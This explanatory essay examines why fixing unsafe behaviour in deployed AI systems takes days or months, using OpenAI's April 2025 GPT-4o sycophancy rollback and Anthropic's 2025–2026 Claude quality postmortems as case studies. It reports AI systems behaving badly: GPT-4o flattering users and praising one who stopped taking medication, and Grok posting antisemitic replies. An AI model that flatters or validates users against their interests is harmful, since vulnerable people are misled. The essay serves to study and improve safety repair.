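# How production ML complexity slows urgent safety fixes after deployment

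## What has to change when a deployed model proves unsafe?

A deployed AI model is one that people already use, whether through a chat product, a programming tool or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Developers test models before release, but some unsafe behaviour still reaches users. In April 2025, for example, an update to ChatGPT led the chatbot to flatter its users and feed their anger, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). There is good reason to expect more such cases. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a response plan for developers of advanced models, points out that testers cannot try every use of a general-purpose model, and that users keep finding ways to extend a model's abilities after its release.

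The developer then has to find the cause, choose a remedy, test it and deliver it to everyone. These steps take time for both engineering and decision-making. How much time each takes depends first on what has to change, which may be the trained model or something else.

### The layers of a deployed model

What users call "the model" is usually a system made of several parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

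The pretrained weights are at the bottom. These numbers set how strongly each unit in a neural network affects the next, and training adjusts them. Pretraining, the first stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Because the model learns its behaviour from examples rather than written instructions, an engineer can't remove an unwanted behaviour by deleting a line of code.

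Post-training adjusts the same weights further. OpenAI describes two steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses written by people or by other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how much each one counts affects how the model behaves. Post-training is a separate layer only in the sense that it happens later. Its effects are stored in the same weights as everything the model learned before, so the only way to remove them is to restore an earlier saved copy.

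The layer above the weights is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The developer can change this plain text without retraining, but a change can still noticeably affect the model's performance. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming assistant, that limited the text between the assistant's actions to 25 words. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

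Filters are separate software that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks harmful content. They can break while the model works normally. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024 and found that malfunctioning filters were the main symptom in 3.8% of the serious ones. Some of those filters let harmful text through, and others blocked harmless requests.

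The scaffolding may also need to change. This is the software that runs tools for the model and manages its context, which is the text the model can see when it writes a reply. Another of the Claude Code faults was in this software. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the assistant seem forgetful and repetitive. The company found no fault in the API.

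The last layer is the servers. Claude's answers intermittently got worse in August and early September 2025, and Anthropic attributed this to "infrastructure bugs alone", as quoted in Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*. Anthropic serves Claude on three hardware platforms, which InfoQ (2025) highlighted as a difficulty. A repair at this level presumably needs checking on each platform.

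A model's unsafe output doesn't reliably show which part of the system needs to change. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI traced the behavior to a software update that had reintroduced obsolete instructions, including one to reply to posts "just like a human", although the replies looked like the product of bad training data. The update had been live for 16 hours when the company switched the bot off, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI said it fixed the problem by removing the old code and restructuring the software around it, and did not mention retraining.

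### Remedies, from the fastest to the slowest

O'Brien and colleagues group the available remedies by type, from limits on particular users to complete shutdown. Ranking them roughly by speed is more useful for studying repair time.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | The instructions the model receives | The weights, and with them the tendency that the new instruction counteracts |
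| Add or tighten a filter | Which requests reach the model and which replies reach the user | The model's tendency to produce the content, and whatever the filter fails to recognise |
| Switch off a feature | What the model can reach or do, such as browsing the web or running code | The same behaviour wherever it does not need that feature |
| Roll back | Which version of the model or its surrounding software receives traffic | Any flaw that the older version already had |
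| Retrain | The weights | Faults in the prompt, the filters, the scaffolding or the servers |
| Withdraw the model | Whether anyone can use it | The cause, which the next model may inherit |

The order is approximate because it is based on how much work each remedy involves and on a handful of incidents. OpenAI's response in April 2025 fits it. The company edited the system prompt in one night, while rolling traffic back to the earlier version took around 24 hours.

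Withdrawal is at the bottom for a different reason from retraining. Cutting off access need not take long. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. But both were so new that little depended on them, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate much longer over a model that many other products have built in. That makes withdrawal slow to decide on, even where it is quick to carry out. (All of this assumes that the developer controls access. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, most of these remedies are unenforceable.)

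A second Grok flaw, from July 2025, shows that a prompt edit can improve a model's behavior without fixing the model itself. Users noticed that the new Grok 4 model often looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on sensitive topics. xAI changed the system prompt and, as The Decoder (2025) reported, said that a fix to the underlying model was still "in the works". Users could see the improvement at once, but the tendency remained in the weights. Retraining does change the weights, but O'Brien and colleagues caution that reinforcement learning from human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the capability to produce them.

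Under time pressure, engineers often change something other than the faulty component. Code bugs were the root cause of 21.5% of the serious Microsoft incidents that Chen and colleagues analysed, but code fixes made up only 7.6% of the remedies. Rollback accounted for 15.2%, and adding or disabling a feature for another 7.6%. They do not list retraining as a category. I would not apply these proportions to safety flaws, which can exist in a service that performs well on every metric its operations team monitors. About 85% of the incidents were failed deployments or slow or unavailable services, and only 14.5% involved bad output.

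Site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running, calls this kind of quick relief a mitigation. In the O'Reilly article *Generic mitigations*, Mace (2020), an engineer at Google, defines a mitigation as any action that reduces the impact of a breakage. Mace wants teams to judge themselves by their time to mitigate rather than their time to fix, and argues that preparing broad mitigations in advance is far easier than getting faster at finding causes. The distinction needs some care with safety flaws, because a mitigation that stops nine bad answers in ten may satisfy an operations team but still let the tenth reach someone.

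### The six parts of repair time

Repair time is the time from a flaw reaching users to its removal for all of them. It is the sum of six parts:

- Detection lasts until someone who can act knows about the flaw. The clock starts with the first effect on users, even if no monitor has noticed anything, which is also how O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* counts it.
- Diagnosis is the search for the layer, and the change within it, that caused the behaviour.
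- Decision covers the choice of whether to act and with which remedy.
- Building is the work of making the fix, from rewriting a sentence in a prompt to running a new round of post-training.
- Validation tests whether the fix works and whether it causes a regression, a behaviour that was acceptable before the change and is worse after it.
- Rollout delivers the fix to everyone.

Dividing the response into stages shows where time can be saved, as in this hypothetical case. A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice for two days before anyone at the company notices. Engineers need nine days to trace the cause to an instruction in the system prompt. Managers take a day to approve a rewrite, the rewrite takes a day, testing takes three and rollout two, for a total of 18 days. Tools that made the rewrite ten times faster would save 0.9 of a day, reducing the total to 17.1 days, while cutting diagnosis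 by a third would save three days.

If a part takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the new total is 1 − *p* + *p*/*s* of the old one, which never falls below 1 − *p* however large *s* gets. Building the fix takes one eighteenth of the total, so even doing it instantly would shorten the repair by less than 6%. The example also shows why Mace's advice is appealing. If the company could return everyone to last month's version without first knowing the cause, users wouldn't have to wait through the nine days of diagnosis, which could continue afterwards.

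Real incidents do not always move through the six parts in order. Chen and colleagues observe that mitigation often goes on alongside diagnosis, and a fix that fails validation sends engineers back to building or an earlier part. The total time should therefore count each hour once, under whichever part was holding up the rest. The nearest published match to the six-part scheme is Chen and colleagues' division into four phases (detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation). Triage, the assignment of an incident to the right team, belongs under diagnosis in the six-part scheme, while their mitigation phase combines decision, building, validation and rollout. A week of waiting for approval and a week of retraining therefore look the same in their figures, which makes the figures less useful for explaining why safety fixes are slow.

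Splitting an incident into phases is ordinary practice at Google, where Taylor (2019) recommends it in *Shrinking the impact of production incidents using SRE principles* as a way to choose which phase to improve. Davidovič used simulations and statistical analysis in a Google report, *Incident Metrics in SRE*, to show that mean times to recovery or mitigation are poorly suited to making decisions or spotting trends. It is therefore safer to ask which phase took the most time in a particular incident than whether a company's average has changed.

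### Hidden technical debt

The structure of a machine-learning system might lengthen these parts, and much of the vocabulary for explaining why comes from *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), a paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt in 1992 to describe how shortcuts that let a team move quickly now make later changes take more work, and increasingly so if nobody goes back to fix them. Sculley, Holt and colleagues argue that machine-learning systems are especially prone to such debt because they have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code as well as others specific to machine learning.

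Three of those further problems matter most for repair. The first is entanglement, which means that changing one input, signal or behaviour of a learned system also changes others. Sculley and colleagues describe it in prediction models. If the typical values of one input signal shift, the importance the model gives to each of the others may shift too, and adding or removing a signal can have the same effect. They call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extend it to training settings and the selection of data. The natural extension to chat models is that correcting one behaviour may disturb another.

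An undeclared consumer is a person, product or system that relies on a model's outputs without the model's maintainers knowing. In an example from Sculley and colleagues, a model writes its predictions to a file or log that other teams can read, and one of those teams builds on them. A later change to the model, even an improvement, can then break something its maintainers don't know exists. Sculley and colleagues add that engineers facing a deadline will naturally use the most convenient signal, so undeclared consumers accumulate unless access controls prevent it.

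A pipeline jungle is a data or training pipeline that has grown by successive additions until nobody can easily trace or change it. The paper describes data preparation that has become a tangle of scraping, joining and sampling steps, with intermediate files. Testing one piece often means running the whole pipeline end to end, which takes a lot of time and computing power.

Sculley and colleagues draw these lessons from practice, crediting what was "learned day to day" and the "accumulated folk wisdom" of their coworkers. Their paper reports no experiment and measures no repair, and they concede that technical debt has no strict metric that a team could track over time. Their descriptions are credible because they ran such systems at very large scale, but the paper provides no estimate of how many days entanglement adds to a repair.

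The paper is also about the cost of maintenance over years. It gives recovery from production incidents only one sentence, which calls for better tools. Applying its argument to urgent safety repair is therefore an inference that could be wrong. Entanglement should lengthen validation, undeclared consumers should lengthen decisions and rollout, and a pipeline jungle should lengthen diagnosis and the building of any fix that involves retraining. But an urgent repair can sometimes bypass the debt. A company can edit a prompt or restore last week's model even if its training pipeline is a mess. Deciding whether to act can also take a month even when the pipeline is clean. The inference holds only if, in actual incidents, the delays came from the tangled parts of the system and the quick remedies were not enough.

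## How did OpenAI undo a ChatGPT update in April 2025?

The April 2025 ChatGPT update changed GPT-4o, the default model at the time. OpenAI withdrew it because the model was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear even when they were wrong or at risk. Outsiders can follow the withdrawal almost day by day from published accounts. OpenAI published a detailed one on 2 May, a week after the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later New York Times article, describes events inside the company, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

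### How the flaw got through testing

Each GPT-4o update began with new post-training. Engineers tested many small adjustments separately, combined the promising ones into a single model and evaluated that model for launch. The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used user feedback, to memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations) and to the freshness of the data, among others. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

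The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the shift worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory also made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more simply that teams examined the update's components and found that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. The two accounts are compatible, but this cause is plausible rather than demonstrated, because OpenAI has not published an experiment that retrains the model without the new signal.

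If the explanation is right, this is a case of entanglement, and testing each adjustment separately could not have revealed the problem. OpenAI also could not have tested every combination, since ten adjustments can be combined in 1,023 ways and each would need its own training run. The company did test the combination it meant to release, but none of its tests before deployment measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

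In the tests that OpenAI did run, the new model generally scored well on fixed sets of questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Those users preferred the new model's responses and were more likely to come back daily. However, some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off.

The accounts differ on how specific that warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company had identified the flaw before anyone complained, which should have shortened the diagnosis. In either case, OpenAI chose to launch the update because the users had reacted well to it, and it later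 called this the wrong decision.

### Five days from release to removal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. In the release notes, it mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds". Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Saturday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattery) and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

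OpenAI spent the weekend watching usage and feedback, and by Sunday had decided to return to the version released in late March. It changed the system prompt late that night and started the rollback on Monday. On Tuesday afternoon, Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and would "hopefully" be finished for paying users later that day, as Fortune reported.

| When | What happened | Part of repair time |
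|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 April | The update reaches all users | Detection |
| Friday 25 to Sunday 27 April | Users complain, and OpenAI monitors usage and feedback | Detection, then decision |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides to revert | Decision |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI edits the system prompt | Building and rollout of a stopgap |
| Monday 28 to Tuesday 29 April | Traffic returns to the March version | Rollout, with some validation along the way |
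| From Monday 28 April | Teams look for the cause | Diagnosis, alongside the rollback |

It is hard to say when OpenAI stopped detecting the problem and began deciding what to do about it. If Altman's admission on Saturday marks the end of detection, OpenAI spent at least a day of the monitoring deciding how bad the problem was. But The Decoder wrote that the model "still" flattered too much, so Altman may have been talking about flattery that predated the update. It is also slightly uncertain when users first had the flawed model, because people in the A/B test had it before 24 April and OpenAI has not said when that test began.

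Counting from Thursday, the repair took about five days. Roughly three and a half days passed before OpenAI changed anything for users, and the rollback took one day, so an instant rollback would have saved about a fifth of the total. The main fix took almost no time to build because it was an existing model, and OpenAI did not have to diagnose the problem before rolling back.

The stopgap, an edit to ChatGPT's system prompt, also gave users some relief on Sunday night without a correct diagnosis. Aidan McLaughlin, who works on model design at OpenAI, said then that the company had launched with a system prompt that had "unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) compares leaked copies of the two prompts. The old one told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to avoid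 "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase had not caused the problem and that the edit was a temporary workaround during the rollback.

OpenAI's lessons mostly concern the period before a release. It promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testers more weight, offer some updates to volunteers first and announce even subtle changes. None of these would make a rollback faster, but focusing on the period before release seems right given how the five days were spent. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025) pointed out in July, however, that nobody outside the company could check whether it had kept its promises.

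### Why a rollback is slower than flipping a switch

OpenAI said the rollback took 24 hours because it needed the time "to manage stability and avoid introducing new issues across the deployment", and has not been more specific. General engineering practice suggests several reasons a rollback might take a day, but any claim about which ones applied at OpenAI would be a guess.

Rolling back a model requires that the old weights still exist and that enough machines load them. A server can't answer requests until all the weights are in its chips' memory, according to *FlashBoot* (2026), a paper on faster loading. Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) note in *InstantInfer* that any change of weights requires reloading the whole model. They measured startup times of about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (individual weights), 160 seconds at around 70 billion and 300 seconds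 above 400 billion.

The size of the files explains part of this. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) found that loading time rises in direct proportion to model size, and a 400-billion-parameter model takes up 800 gigabytes at the common two bytes per parameter. Other start-up work can take longer than loading. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026), loading the weights accounted for only 5–11% of the start-up time. *HydraServe* (2025) found that fetching the weights from remote storage was the slowest step on one commercial cloud platform, and that models starting on the same server can compete for its network connection. If a rollback starts many copies at once, each may therefore take longer to start than these measurements suggest.

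Five minutes is still far less than 24 hours, and the rest of the time probably comes from making the change while people are using the service. *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, an article from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes the usual method, a rolling update, in which engineers change one batch of machines at a time while the others keep serving requests. With *n* batches, each needing *l* minutes to load and *w* minutes of monitoring, the whole change takes *n* × (*l* + *w*) minutes.

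Suppose a company moves 2% of its machines at a time, so that *n* is 50. If each batch takes five minutes to load and is then watched for 20 minutes, the rollback takes 1,250 minutes, or about 21 hours. Even with instant loading, it would take about 17 hours. The batch size and watching time are invented, but the example shows how a rollback can take most of a day even if each machine is ready within minutes. The company could shorten the watching time if it were willing to risk an outage. OpenAI rolled back the update for free users before paying ones, which is consistent with moving traffic in groups.

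A blue/green deployment allows a faster rollback. Engineers keep the old version running on its own machines for a set time after the new one takes over, so they can go back by redirecting traffic, which AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS* describes as immediate. But the company needs two complete environments throughout that time. That is affordable for an ordinary website, but for a chatbot with 500 million weekly users, the figure in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it could mean a second fleet of expensive chips sitting mostly idle.

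Even when the old model is loaded and ready, the systems around it must be compatible with it. According to AWS, the most common reason that Amazon's engineers could not roll back was a change in how programs store or exchange data. If a new version starts compressing the data it saves, the old version can't read anything saved since the change. Problems can also arise while both versions are running. In another of the article's examples, servers signal each other every five seconds to show that they are working, and an update changes the interval to ten. Servers on the old version then treat the updated ones as failed and cut the connection.

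AWS avoids such traps by making risky changes in two steps. Engineers first update every server to read both the old and new formats, then usually wait a few days before any server starts writing the new one. They also test the rollback before release, in an environment that runs both versions at once.

ChatGPT has its own versions of this problem. The April update changed when GPT-4o saved memories, according to OpenAI's release notes. Memories saved during those days presumably stayed in users' accounts after the March version returned. The newer model's flattery may also have carried over in open conversations. If someone started a chat on Saturday and continued it on Wednesday, the older model received the newer model's flattering replies as context, and a language model tends to continue in the style of the text before it. OpenAI has not reported trouble from either the memories or the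 open conversations.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on a later model, mentions that the company also adjusted the system prompt "for the model that remained in production". If that model was the restored March version, OpenAI served the old weights with a changed prompt, not exactly what users had in early April, and that combination needed some testing of its own.

### Why this was an easy case

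Few safety fixes will have this many advantages. The March version had served the same users until a few days earlier, so OpenAI knew it could handle the traffic. OpenAI also ran the service itself, so nobody had to install anything. The flaw may not have reached other companies' products. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that the update was available only in ChatGPT, not through the API. But The Decoder noted that one of the model names in the API always pointed to the latest ChatGPT model, so some developers may have received the update.

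The flaw was also easy to see. Within hours, people posted screenshots of absurd praise, and some replies were dangerous. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for speaking the truth. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, argued that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was so bad at it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) quotes his warning that more skilful, harder-to-detect flattery would come.

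Less visible signs of the problem had appeared in March, a month before the update, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress and did not see how widespread such conversations were. The company detected the problem within days when people joked about it on social media, but took much longer to detect it in private conversations.

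### When there is nothing good to go back to

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to the March version of ChatGPT, even though it was sycophantic too, because an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Altman had complained that weekend about "the last couple of" updates, which included the March one. The five-day repair therefore removed the worst of the flattery but left a milder form in place for hundreds of millions of people.

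The structure of the system mattered most here, because the coding gains and the flattery were in the same weights. OpenAI had to accept or reject each version whole, so going further back would have meant losing more of the coding gains. A company that put safety first could still have chosen differently. OpenAI also had no sycophancy test in its deployment process, so it probably could not say how much less sycophantic the March version was, or how much better an older one would have been.

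How much that choice harmed people is unknown. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalised and three died. The newspaper's report doesn't tie most of these cases to a particular version of the model, so they can't be used to determine how much harm an older version would have prevented.

A deeper fix for sycophancy required new training, as outside experts had expected. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5, which it released on 7 August, 100 days after the rollback. On a sycophancy test where lower is better, the main GPT-5 chat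 model scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests on live traffic, OpenAI found that sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

OpenAI was still working on the problem on 3 October, when it released a further update that it says cut the share of unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%. The repair took five days if the flaw is defined as the April flattery, but more than six months if it is defined as the wider tendency to validate vulnerable users.

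Restoring an earlier version of a model doesn't fix a flaw that all the available versions share, whether it is a dangerous behavior they all learned or a weakness that nobody had noticed. The developer then has to rely on prompts, filters or restrictions while it trains a new model.

In other cases the older version lacks the new flaw but has a worse one. For example, GPT-5's main chat model did significantly worse than GPT-4o at avoiding threatening hate speech in one of OpenAI's evaluations, and the company promised improvements. Returning everyone to GPT-4o would have undone that regression, but sycophancy on OpenAI's test would have been nearly three times as high. (OpenAI brought GPT-4o back that August as an option for paying users, but only because people missed it, as Willison (2025) recorded.) A team considering a rollback therefore has to test the old model for every concern that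 has come up since its release, which adds validation time to a remedy that is supposed to be quick.

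## Why does it take so long to find the cause?

OpenAI could undo its April 2025 update before diagnosing the problem, because one release had reached everyone on a known date and the previous version was still available. Developers need a diagnosis first when they have made many changes and don't know which one to undo. Anthropic has described two such cases in detail. Both times, several faults overlapped and each affected a different group of users, so the complaints did not point to any one cause.

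### Telling a fault from bad luck

A chat model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software then picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. The same prompt can therefore produce a good reply one minute and a poor one the next, even when nothing is broken. If an accounting program adds up an invoice wrongly, an engineer can usually repeat the steps and see the same error. An engineer who repeats a prompt after a complaint learns much less, because one more reply, good or bad, doesn't prove whether the first was a fluke or a sign that something has changed.

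Test scores vary by chance too. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at a standard set of programming tasks, using three models and two kinds of scaffolding. When a model was scored on one attempt per task, its score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which attempt was used. The standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to make a model always choose the most likely token. Scores also depend on the machines that run the test. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports internal experiments in which scores on one coding benchmark differed by 6 points between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources.

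Suppose a change really lowers a model's score by 3 points, and the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between the average of *n* runs before the change and *n* runs after it has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(2/*n*). With one run each, that is 2.1 points, so a 3-point drop could easily be luck. With ten runs each, it is 0.67 points, and a 3-point drop is very unlikely to be luck. An engineer can get a clear answer by doing ten times as many runs, but has to do this again for every suspected change.

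Faults that affect only part of the traffic are harder still to see. If a fault affects a share *q* of requests and lowers their success rate by *d*, the overall success rate falls by *q* × *d*. For example, if a fault lowers the success rate from 80% to 30% on the requests it affects, overall success falls by 0.4 percentage points when it affects 0.8% of requests and by 8 points when it affects 16%.

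A common rule of thumb is that an engineer needs to grade about 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*δ*² replies from before a drop, and as many from after it, to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall of *δ* from a success rate of *p*. The smaller drop requires 160,000 replies on each side, and the larger requires 400. The success rates here are invented, but the two shares come from a real fault at Anthropic.

### Three faults on three kinds of chip

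Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) covers the server faults in August and September of that year. Claude runs on three hardware platforms, Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and Anthropic says engineers have to check every infrastructure change on all of them. The company sells access to Claude directly and through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

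| Fault | What went wrong | Reached users | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August | Fix deployed on 4 September and in place everywhere by 18 September |
| Output corruption | A wrong setting on TPU servers put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English replies | 25 August | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | Software that picks the next token sometimes discarded the likeliest one | 25 or 26 August | Rolled back for the Haiku 3.5 model on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September |

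The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong kind of server. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted.

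The harm was also very uneven. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, that person's follow-up messages usually went there too, so a few users had persistent trouble while most had none. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, where customers would have had good reason to doubt the complaints online.

The routing repair took 44 days. Finding the cause took a month of that, mainly because for most of the month nobody was sure there was a problem. Users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It started investigating only late in the month, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. If the jump in complaints on 29 August marks the end of detection, detection took 24 days, diagnosing the problem and building the fix took six, and rollout took 14.

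Anthropic has not explained why the rollout took two weeks. Part of the delay may be because it does not control every system at Amazon and Google, but the fix also did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September.

A company can easily conclude too early that a repair is finished. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its public status page, listed the routing error as resolved on 9 September, a week before the fix had reached all of the company's own platform. It also listed the compiler bug as resolved, but three days later the company found that Opus 3 had the same bug.

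#### How an old workaround hid the compiler bug

The compiler bug was the hardest of the three to trace. A compiler translates engineers' code into instructions for a particular chip. To choose each token Claude writes, software ranks the possible next tokens, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99, and then draws one of them. Claude is too large for one chip, so this ranking has to combine results from dozens of chips.

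In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes went missing when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround. By August 2025, they had traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision, with some steps using 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit. They rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they believed was no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding another bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. This method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

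The failures appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran just before or after, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back that model's code as a precaution. They eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

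A fix that was correct in isolation broke something else because the system had come to depend on an eight-month-old patch in a way nobody knew about. This is close to what Sculley and colleagues meant by hidden debt, although the dependency was in the serving software and didn't involve training.

#### Why the tests and the engineers missed it

Before a change reaches everyone, Anthropic runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, checks some outputs by hand and tries the change on a small group of users. These checks didn't catch the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A benchmark that scores only the final answer can therefore miss a garbled step in the middle of a task. Tests that send prompts straight to a healthy server would also have missed the routing error, because it happened on the way to the server.

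Privacy rules also slowed the search. Willison noted that Anthropic's internal controls limit when engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. An engineer who saw a complaint on social media often could not look at the conversation behind it. Changing the policy could shorten this delay, but letting engineers read private conversations freely would seriously weaken users' privacy.

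Anthropic also lacked a clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes, so when negative reports jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to the load-balancing change made the same day. A dated list of changes beside a graph of complaints might have helped, though a company that changes its systems many times a day would still have had several possible causes to check.

Anthropic promised evaluations that more reliably distinguish a working system from a broken one, continuous quality evaluations on the live service, and better tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically, and complained that the company was just relying more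 on evaluations. His criticism is slightly unfair, since Anthropic did add a test for unexpected characters, but he has a point about the compiler bug. A direct test of whether the token-picking code keeps the most likely token does not depend on noisy scores, although it would have needed to cover the batch sizes that triggered the failure.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Seven months later Anthropic published another postmortem, about Claude Code. Users had seen widely different symptoms depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The problems again had three causes, which lasted 34, 15 and 4 days.

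The longest-lasting problem came from a deliberate change. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added start-up notices and made the effort selector more visible, but most users kept the default. The company restored the old setting on 7 April.

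Little of those 34 days can have been spent building the fix, which only changed one default value. Anthropic had announced the original change in the product, so the likely cause was also obvious. I think most of the delay went into deciding that the trade-off was wrong, though Anthropic has not published enough about its internal discussions to rule out some confusion over the cause.

The 15-day fault was the bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It reached users on 26 March, and engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug had passed several human and automated code reviews, use by Anthropic's own staff, and automated tests, which rarely include an hour of idle time.

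Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One tested a different way of queuing messages and ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers could therefore test the same version customers had and still see a working product.

By deleting old reasoning, the bug also stopped the system from reusing text it had already processed. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected, but a team sorting complaints by symptom might reasonably have treated this as a separate problem. Both the bug and the lower reasoning effort could make Claude seem less intelligent, and some users had both for 12 days, from 26 March to 7 April. After Anthropic restored the higher effort setting, Claude was still forgetful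 in long sessions for another three days, which could have made a correct fix look like a failed one.

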